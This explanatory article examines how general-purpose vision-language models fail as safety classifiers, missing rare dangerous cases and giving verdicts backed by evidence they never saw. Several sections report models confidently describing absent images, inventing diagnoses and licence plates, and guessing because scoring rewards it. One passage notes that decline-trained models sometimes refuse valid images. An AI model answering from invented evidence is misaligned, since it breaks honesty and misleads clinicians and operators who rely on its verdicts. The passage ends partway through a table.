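# Unsupported Verdicts and Missed Rare Cases: General-Purpose Vision-Language Models on Specialised Safety Classification

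## How a vision-language model classifies, and why a rare class can disappear

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Because it follows instructions in ordinary language, anyone can use it as a classifier by writing a prompt such as "Is this web page malicious?", "Does this X-ray scan show a weapon?" or "Is this photograph genuine?" The model's answer is its verdict, the label it gives the item. A general-purpose model has not been trained specifically for the task. If it is also given no solved examples, the use is called zero-shot. A domain-specific model has learned from labelled examples from its field, often through fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a particular task.

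Two failures recur when general-purpose models judge danger. One is the unsupported verdict, in which a model gives a label, right or wrong, and cites evidence that is absent from the input or played no part in its answer. For example, a model might receive a screenshot of a bank's login page that leaves out the address bar, and answer that the page is phishing because the web address contains a misspelling. The page may well be phishing, but the model made up the misspelling, since the screenshot shows no address.

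The other failure is missing a rare case. Suppose a warehouse sends a model 10,000 short camera clips a week, and in one of them a worker collapses behind a pallet. If the model labels every clip "normal activity", its accuracy for the week is 99.99%, even though it missed the collapse.

### From image to label

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*LRCP*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each patch. The projector converts these features into the format the language model uses for words. In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly documented model, the projector joins the features of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network. The language model processes the projector's outputs, called visual tokens, together with the prompt's tokens, which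 are words or pieces of words. It then generates its answer one token at a time, basing each one on all the tokens before it.

Training usually has two stages, according to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Developers first adjust only the projector while the language model stays frozen, then train on instructions about images. Neither stage has to include anything about weapons or tumours. When asked to classify an image as "benign" or "malicious", the language model tends to produce whichever word is the more likely continuation of the image and the prompt. It generates any reasons the prompt asks for in the same way, so it can give a fluent reason that matches no detail in the picture.

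Some papers use the name VLM for a different design, which *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes. An image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs into a shared space, and the model labels each image with the closest caption ("a photo of a ..."). It generates no text, so it gives no reasons for the label.

A conventional trained classifier outputs a score, and a separate rule flags the item if the score is above a decision threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, scikit-learn sets the threshold at a probability of 50%, but the guide warns that this may not suit the task.

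A generated answer merges the two steps, so the operator receives only a word, and the threshold is somewhere inside the model. Some answers are also unclear. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) reports that the small model MiniCPM gave no clear decision on 92% of the images in one test set under one prompt, and on 20% under another. Someone then has to choose whether to count an unclear answer as "private" or "public", and that choice largely determines how many private images the system misses.

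A user can recover a score from the model's token probabilities, but many hosted services restrict access to them. Erickson and Salehi (2026) recovered such scores for radiology at the Mayo Clinic in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*. They labelled the options with letters in the prompt and asked for a single letter in reply. The server returned the twenty most likely first tokens with their probabilities. The researchers then dropped every token that was not an option letter and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The result resembles a classifier's score, although the model was not trained to produce one.

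That score may not be reliable. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven open models of an older generation, including Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision, on the same safety question in 15 wordings. For the same input, the probability of "unsafe" varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. That is enough to move many items across a 50% threshold. With a prompt of middling quality, the models' confidence also exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

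### Counting the errors

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 items are malicious, so the prevalence (the share of items that truly belong to the dangerous class) is 1%. A detector flags 80 of the malicious items and 5% of the harmless ones. A confusion matrix counts the items for each combination of true label and verdict.

| | Flagged as malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 80 (true positives) | 20 (misses, or false negatives) | 100 |
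| Truly benign | 495 (false alarms, or false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The usual measures are all built from these four cells:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly dangerous items that the model flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 495/9,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous: 80/575, or 13.9%.
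- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 9,485/10,000, or 94.9%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 23.7%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class with equal weight and comes to 60.5%.

A model that answers "benign" every time has an accuracy of 99%, four points higher than the detector's, but its recall is zero. The failure shows in its macro-F1, which is just under 50%, and in its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), which is 50% compared with the detector's 87.5%.

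This happens with real models too. One of Erickson and Salehi's tasks asked 11 yes-or-no questions about the tubes and lines visible on each of 500 chest radiographs, and on average 13% of the true answers were "yes". One model, Clef, was right 87.1% of the time, about the same as if it had answered "no" to every question. It answered "yes" to only 2.7% of the questions, and never for the five labels with fewer than 20 positive cases. Clef's developers made it by giving the general-purpose VLM Qwen3.8-27B an output stage that returns a probability for every option. Qwen3.8-27B was right only 45.5% of the time because it answered "yes" far too often, but its balanced accuracy was higher than Clef's.

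Precision depends on prevalence as much as on the detector. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the standard example of breast cancer screening. With 80% sensitivity, a 10% false-positive rate and a prevalence of 1%, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect outside medicine in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They ran one detector, which identifies economic announcements from sudden price moves in stock-index futures, on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% when every date had a real announcement, 91% at a prevalence of 82%, and 18% at a prevalence of 10.5%. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third set. Similarly, precision measured on a benchmark in which half the items are malicious would overstate precision on a stream in which one in a hundred is.

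### When to flag

The arithmetic of rare events is easier in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the prevalence, so at 1% they are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the item is malicious, divided by its probability if the item is benign. For the detector above, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80%/5%, or 16, which gives posterior odds of 16/99 and a probability of 13.9%, the same as the precision.

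An individual item can carry stronger evidence than the average flag. If what the image shows is 30 times as common among malicious items as among benign ones (a likelihood ratio of 30), the posterior odds are 30/99 and the probability that the item is malicious is 23%, so "benign" is still the most likely label. At 1% prevalence, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds and 891 to reach a 90% probability. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates the same figure of 99 for tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial.

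Whether to flag is a separate question, and the answer depends on costs. Let p be the probability that the item is malicious, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a miss, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because it does harm only if the item is benign. Letting the item pass has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper action when

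p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

This is a special case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more probable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and the item at 23% is far above it.

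With these numbers, an item with no evidence either way stays at the prior probability of 1%, slightly above the threshold of 1/101. The rule would therefore flag everything except items that look safer than average. An operator who finds this absurd probably does not believe that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold is 9.1%, and the rule flags an item only if its evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 9.9.

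The invented detector can show how much hangs on the threshold. Assume that the scores of benign and malicious items follow two bell curves of equal width, whose distance apart follows from the 80% recall and the 5% false-positive rate. Moving the threshold then gives these results for the same 10,000 items (some figures are rounded, and the cost counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100):

| Rule | Malicious items found | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
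|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | none | 10,000 |
| Flag when "malicious" is the likelier label (above 50%) | 27 | 10 | 73% | 7,300 |
| Threshold of the example | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | 2,500 |
| Flag above 1/101 | 89 | 1,070 | 7.7% | 2,130 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

So a model that always gave the most probable label would miss 73 of the 100 malicious items, even if its probabilities were perfectly correct and nothing was wrong with its perception or knowledge. The rare class mostly disappears because choosing the likelier label is the wrong rule when a miss has serious consequences.

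Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, since it doesn't change how much the two curves overlap. Recalibration, which rescales scores to match observed frequencies, has a similar limit. Pollanen proves that it leaves the available likelihood ratios unchanged as long as the items stay in the same order. A threshold chosen on one collection may also fail on another. Weng and colleagues set thresholds that kept the false-positive rate within 5% on one safety benchmark, but the average rate exceeded 5% on a second.

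Probabilities also need converting when the prevalence changes. Elkan's formula for this is equivalent to replacing the old prior odds with the new ones. If an item correctly gets a 90% probability of being malicious in a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign items, its likelihood ratio is 9. In a stream where 1% of items are malicious, the same item has an 8.3% probability of being malicious.

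### Three causes of a miss

A model can label a dangerous item "benign" because it does not detect the sign of danger or because it has not learned what the sign means. It can also give the dangerous label a higher probability on dangerous items than on benign ones, yet still answer "benign". Erickson and Salehi's November 2026 tests include a fair example of each failure. Their main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on a classification threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking.

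Perception fails when the sign does not survive the journey from pixels to tokens. It may be too small, or lie in a frame that the system never sampled. Qwen3.8-27B had to find the same 18 abnormalities in written reports of chest CT scans and in the scans themselves, on largely different sets of patients. From the reports, which state the answer, its AUROC was 0.992. From the scans it was 0.668. Lung nodules, present in 51 of the 100 scans, came out slightly worse than guessing. The language side evidently handles the names of the findings, and the loss occurs somewhere between the image and those names. (A ranking score cannot show whether the encoder dropped the nodule or the model never learned what a nodule looks like on a slice.)

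A text-only task can separate missing knowledge from errors in reading images. The models read descriptions of medical devices and judged whether each was safe in an MRI scanner, safe under conditions, or unsafe. A description might mention a ferromagnetic part, but the model had to know why that matters. Qwen3.8-27B classified 55% of the devices correctly and Gemma 4 31B classified 68% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Both figures may overstate the models' knowledge, since some descriptions stated the answer. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model with medical training, never answered "unsafe".

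The clearest example of a model ranking classes well but choosing badly came from a non-safety task, naming the type of a brain MRI scan. Qwen3.8-27B ranked the four types almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989) but never chose FLAIR. It labelled 84 of the 100 FLAIR scans as T2 and the other 16 as T1. For example, a model could give FLAIR a probability of 0.3 on FLAIR scans and 0.05 on all others, but give T2 a probability of 0.6 on those same FLAIR scans. It would then rank FLAIR perfectly and still answer T2 on every FLAIR scan. Clef, which is built on Qwen3.8-27B, correctly identified 90 of the 100 FLAIR scans.

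One caveat applies to all of this. Qwen3.8-27B normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, and the experimenters had switched that off.

The gap between the information in a model's features and the information it uses in its answers also appears outside radiology. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compared the answers of eight VLMs with a simple linear classifier applied to each model's own image features. The VLMs' answers often did no better than the classifier.

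Signal detection theory can separate a model's ability to discriminate between classes from its tendency to favour one answer, even when the model outputs only "yes" or "no". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the formulas for sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is recall, F is the false-positive rate and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the classes apart, and a positive c means it favours "no". The invented detector has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.4.

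*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 19 models. Claude Fable 5, a July 2026 release, had the highest sensitivity (d′ of 3.4) but leaned strongly towards "AI" (criterion of −0.97). It caught every generated portrait and also called 23% of the real photographs fake. The older Llama 4 Maverick leaned the other way (+1.45) and accepted almost everything as real. A strong model can therefore have a badly placed criterion, and moving the criterion is much easier than improving the model's perception. A low d′ calls for better input or better training, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to perceive a sign or didn't know what it meant. Separating the two takes a further test, such as describing the sign to the model in words and asking what it means.

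### Where the lean comes from

A zero-shot model that judges each image without seeing the others cannot learn how common dangerous items are. Unless the prompt states how many there are, any tendency to answer "normal" comes from the model's training or the wording of the prompt.

A model's lean toward one answer can therefore make it report a finding far too often or far too rarely. Erickson and Salehi asked for the severity of motion blur in 436 brain scans, 70% of which had moderate or severe blur. Qwen3.8-27B called every one of them "none or minimal". A cautious guess from the base rate cannot explain this, because most of the scans had substantial blur. Erickson and Salehi suspect that averaging the verdicts on about 42 slices per scan may have diluted blur visible on only a few. On the chest CT scans, the same model answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, although only 17% of the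 findings were present. MedGemma called 93% of the brain scans "severe", even though it ranked them by severity better than any other model in the study.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. In the privacy study, one prompt raised a model's accuracy on a set of images while bringing it close to labelling all of them "public". Telling a model the prevalence does affect its answers, at least when it is judging texts rather than images. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six families of open language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The answers moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share.

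The size of the shift was also wrong. Raising the prevalence from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge would multiply its posterior odds by 16 too. On the logarithmic scale that Laubrock used, models with only their initial training made 6 to 51% of that shift. After the further training that turns them into assistants, five of the six overshot it, by factors of 1.3 to 3.9. Stating the prevalence in the prompt is therefore worth trying, but it does not replace a score and a threshold checked against labelled cases.

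A class can be rare in use, meaning that few of the items the model receives belong to it, or rare in the training data. Rarity in use affects precision and the choice of threshold, however well the model has learned the subject. Rarity in the training data weakens the model's perception and knowledge of the class, and may bias it towards labels that appeared more often. The two kinds of rarity often occur together, but not always. Photographs of handguns are common on the web, but handguns are rare in hand luggage. An unusual skin disease may be rare in the training data and still make up half the cases at a specialist clinic.

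Models are worse at recognising objects that are rare in their training data. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025), a Gemini model and a GPT-4 model, both since surpassed by newer models, recognised 79 to 82% of products that are common on the web, but only 30 to 32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 images online. Models also recognise familiar objects less well in unusual settings. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested five families of object detectors and image–text similarity models, none of which generate answers. All five did worse on objects in untypical surroundings, by 5.4 to 11 percentage points. The gap persisted as the training data grew from about 100,000 images to about two billion.

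Conventional classifiers can also miss rare classes entirely. Elkan describes a standard decision-tree method that, when all classes but one are rare in its training set, often prunes the tree to a single node and gives every item the common label. Developers can correct this imbalance by reweighting or resampling the training examples, but a zero-shot user has no training set to rebalance and can only change the prompt, the threshold or the model.

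## Diagnoses and answers given without an image

The simplest test for unsupported verdicts is to ask a model about an image without attaching one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. These were leading models in late 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions from 20 subject areas, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text, with no hint that anything was missing. Averaged over the subject areas, every model gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time, when it should have asked for the image.

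Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes visual input that does not exist and shows no sign of doubt. Their count is somewhat generous, because GPT-5 acted as judge and any reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor hedged counted as a mirage. Even so, the examples are hard to dismiss. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90 to 100% for most models.

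The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached, but none was. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single outcomes, but the model named diseases more often than it gave these two outcomes combined. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. GPT-5 also gave false reassurance in Phantom-0, where it wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality.

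Images sometimes go missing in hospitals, for example when a retrieval fails, a patient record arrives without its scan, or a software agent passes on only the description of the patient (*Hearsay*, 2026). The diagnoses that models then invent vary systematically with the demographic details in the text. Models can also invent answers when they are given an irrelevant image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured mirage rates of 57 to 75% in 14 models, using unrelated and blank images across ten subject areas.

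### How much of a benchmark score survives

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks. Three cover general material: MMMU-Pro (university-level questions in 30 subjects), Video-MMMU (academic videos) and Video-MME (videos of many kinds). The other three are biomedical: VQA-RAD (yes-or-no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions with clinical images). The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The result for each pairing of model and benchmark is a mirage score:

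mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that gets 60% right with images and 45% without has a mirage score of 75%. On average, the four models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images. Average scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

Part of that is luck, which the mirage score does not subtract. Random guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, so a model with 75% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 67% even if the wording contained no clues. With five options, chance accuracy is 20%, the baseline that *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) states for its exam questions. The prompts also named the dataset, and the multiple-choice prompts required exactly one answer, which left no option to say that the image was missing.

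To fix this, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean. Every model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester deletes each question that at least one model got right, then runs all the models on the remaining questions with images. The table gives the results for three models, with mirage scores calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
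|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
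| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the three models with images, gained more accuracy from the images than it had achieved from the text alone. These counts therefore do not support the statement by Asadi and colleagues that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every pairing.

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three. However, it also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete nearly half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered without the images. The remaining questions are also a skewed sample, because every model's text-based guess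 on them was wrong. That probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% chance level on the cleaned MicroVQA even with the images. Asadi and colleagues limit the cleaned scores to comparisons among the models used in the cleaning. For the longer term, they recommend private or regularly renewed benchmarks, because public ones end up in training data.

### From the question to the invented detail

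The wording of a question can reveal much of the answer. For example, asking what type of fracture is visible implies that there is a fracture. The answer options and the habits of the dataset's writers narrow the possibilities further. To test how much such cues help, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it never had images, it must have relied on regularities in the text. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned the patterns of particular datasets or had been trained on some of their questions.

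Models generate the visual details through the same token-by-token process as the answer. In the training data, the reply to a question about a scan usually describes a scan. A question that makes a certain answer likely therefore also makes a description of a matching image likely. Asadi and colleagues rarely found any mention of a shortcut in the models' written reasoning. The models described an image that would lead to the chosen answer.

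Why does training on millions of real images not stamp this out? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give an answer in terms of the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each example the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Write Q for the question, V for the image, A for the answer, and H for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. The best possible model that uses the image reaches an average loss of H(A | Q, V). The best possible model that ignores it reaches H(A | Q). The gap between them is

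H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 95% likely, the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits. If both answers are equally likely, it can save a whole bit. So on predictable questions, training pushes only weakly towards looking.

Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss tells the model what to do with one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

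p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, estimated from the training data. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so the imputed scan tends to show disease, which would account for Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of melanoma and heart attack. The formula is an assumption about how models behave, and nobody has observed a model carrying out this averaging.

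As the account predicts, training models to decline when the evidence is missing reduces mirages. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, mostly from older generations such as Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Each training question appeared four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same type, and an image from another field. The correct response in the last three cases was to decline. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Generic refusal training did not produce the effect, so the models needed to see examples of missing evidence. The trained models also sometimes declined valid images, with rates ranging from 3.5 to 25% over four training runs of one model.

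### Why guessing pays

Another explanation is the way developers score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is about language models in general, but its argument also applies to images. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is the better choice however small p is. A blind guess among five options is worth 0.2 points on average. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward guessing, even if they don't intend to.

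Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At 90%, it is zero. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. A blind guess among five options loses 7 points on average. This is the same cost-based decision threshold, applied to whether the model should answer.

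In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, all chosen because they require an image, and replaced each image with a white rectangle. The instructions explicitly allowed the model to abstain. The model remarked that the image was unusable in 35 cases, but still answered confidently in 29 of them.

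Scoring explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but it does not directly explain why the model invents an image, since it could guess and admit to guessing. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. If the model guesses better when it proceeds as though the image were there, accuracy scores reward that too, which could explain the invented images. Asadi and colleagues take the drop as a sign of two distinct modes of operation, but they have not traced the mechanism inside the model, and the extra instruction may have lowered accuracy in another way, for instance by making the model more cautious.

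A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model's confidence falls when the image is missing. If the model assigns 95% confidence to a diagnosis based on an imaginary scan, it will answer even at t = 0.9. Penalties and training on blank or mismatched images therefore address different parts of the problem, and a system that screens real cases probably needs both.

### Does a model ignore an image it has?

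All these results concern absent or useless images, but an operator mostly wants to know about the ordinary case, in which the image has arrived and the answer looks reasonable. High accuracy without images shows that the answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions, but a model that can guess them may still use an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this point and say they do not claim that models never use images.

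Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the behaviour inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while the models had the image. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled a model's response to the image "mirage-like" if it gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if it said without the image that it could not answer. They then paired paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had received opposite labels, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the topic.

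The classifiers, called probes, take as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. Linear probes on the model's main internal state identified the label with 57 to 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 45 to 67%. The probes were more accurate on every benchmark, though by little more than one percentage point in the closest case. Probes given the change in activations caused by adding the image did far better, reaching up to 97%, but this result is less impressive because the labels came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

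Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise two mechanisms, based on differences between benchmarks. With "textual biases", the model answers from the wording and ignores visual information. With "spurious images", it internally constructs false visual content and answers from that. Their main evidence is a measure of how much the question text alone raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the text helped on MMMU-Pro (+1.20) and MedXpertQA (+0.30) but hurt on VQA-RAD (−0.41), where the probes worked best. They reason that the model must have used imagined visual content on VQA-RAD, since the text did not help there. One of their own results fits poorly with this reasoning. If a mix of the two mechanisms had blurred the signal on the other benchmarks, training probes only on questions that need an image should have sharpened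 it, but it did not. If the hypothesis holds, removing giveaway wording from datasets would reduce textual biases but not spurious images.

A deeper weakness of the labels, and of any comparison with a missing image, is that a model may give the same answer with and without the image because the image confirms what the wording suggested. How firmly the model holds to its answer does not show whether it used the image either. When Felizzi et al. told their model that invented colleagues disagreed with its verdict, it changed the verdict on 94% of the questions with the real image and 98% with the blank one. When they only asked whether it was sure, it changed its verdict more often with the real image (63%) than with the blank one (52%).

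A better test keeps the question the same and changes the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each radiograph with one from another patient. In one version, the new image matched the original on whether the finding in question was present, and in the other it did not. The table shows how often three of the models changed an initially correct answer.

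| Model | Changed when the right answer stayed the same | Changed when the right answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, an older medical model, answered "yes" to everything and ignored the image. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but about equally often whether or not the finding had changed, so its answers did not follow the image's content. Qwen3-VL-32B reproduced 64% of its correct answers without a radiograph, but the swap shows that its answers still depended considerably on the image. A model can therefore use the image even if it often answers correctly without it.

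To show that a model ignores an image, a tester has to show that when replacing the image changes the right answer, the model's answers change no more than they would with any other replacement. The tester also needs repeated runs, because Felizzi and colleagues saw 5 to 8% of verdicts change between identical runs. Even then, it may be unclear whether the model ignored the image or misread it. Qwen3-VL-32B kept about half of its correct answers when the radiograph contradicted them, and either explanation is possible. To tell these apart, the tester needs evidence that the model can perceive the decisive detail from the image alone.

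### Recalling the familiar picture

In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) supply that evidence for famous photographs, film stills and paintings. They made 1,507 edited versions, most of which contradict one known fact, for instance by adding a person who had died before the event. Two conventional detectors that look for traces of editing did barely better than chance on these images, so a model has to notice the false fact. The 36 models in the study include GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was released in September 2026.

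In 132 of the images, the editors replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one. When asked who was in the picture, Kimi K3 named the original person in 62% of its responses, and the worst model did so in 73%. Inferring the person's identity from the rest of the scene, which is intact, is understandable, but it becomes an error when the model has to judge whether the photograph is genuine. Bao and colleagues therefore also showed the models the faces alone. Kimi K3 could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it judged 64% of the full photographs for those 55 authentic. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better. It distinguished 81 pairs of faces and judged 30% of the corresponding photographs authentic. An inability to see the difference cannot explain these errors, because the models had told the same faces apart when shown them alone.

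Correct verdicts often lacked support too. When the prompt told the models to check people, objects and period against what they knew, Gemini 3.8 Flash called 80.5% of the edited images fake, but it identified the altered element or the false fact in only 55.1%. For GPT-5.6 the figures were 61.0% and 36.0%. In about a quarter of the forgeries, then, each model reached the right label without the right reason. (About a tenth of the edits contradict no fact, so a perfect score on reasons was hardly possible.)

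Bao and colleagues think that recognising a scene leads a model to check its memory of the picture instead of the picture itself. They tested this on 145 images with a public figure added away from the centre. Telling the models the true event and date barely helped, and no model identified the added figure in more than two additional images. When they gave the same information but cropped away the familiar composition, all 21 models that usually recognised the images and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries gave well-founded verdicts more often. Cropping may also have helped by devoting more of the visual tokens to the added figure. Models that seldom recognised the scenes gained almost nothing from cropping, which favours the memory explanation, but they are a weak control because they were poor at identifying forgeries in any condition.

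## Surveillance and household video: missed incidents and false alarms

Almost everything in surveillance footage is routine, and a model has to notice the few seconds that are not. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose model can do this without being trained for the task. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, on two collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, in which annotators had marked every frame as normal or anomalous.

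The researchers cut the videos into clips of one, two or three seconds. A clip counted as anomalous if it contained at least one anomalous frame. This rule is strict, since a model that answers "normal" for a three-second clip is marked as missing an anomaly even if only the last frame is anomalous.

They wrote one prompt and had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write 12 more, in short, medium and long forms. Most prompts defined an anomaly as human behaviour that is out of the ordinary, unexpected or unsafe, and all required a single-digit answer, 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal. Each prompt had a second version with an added sentence listing the types of anomaly in the dataset, such as fighting or theft. The table shows four of the 78 comparisons between the two versions.

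| Footage, prompt and clip length | Types listed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, medium ChatGPT prompt, 3 s | no | 4.46% | 100% | 0.09 |
| | yes | 53.33% | 81.16% | 0.64 |
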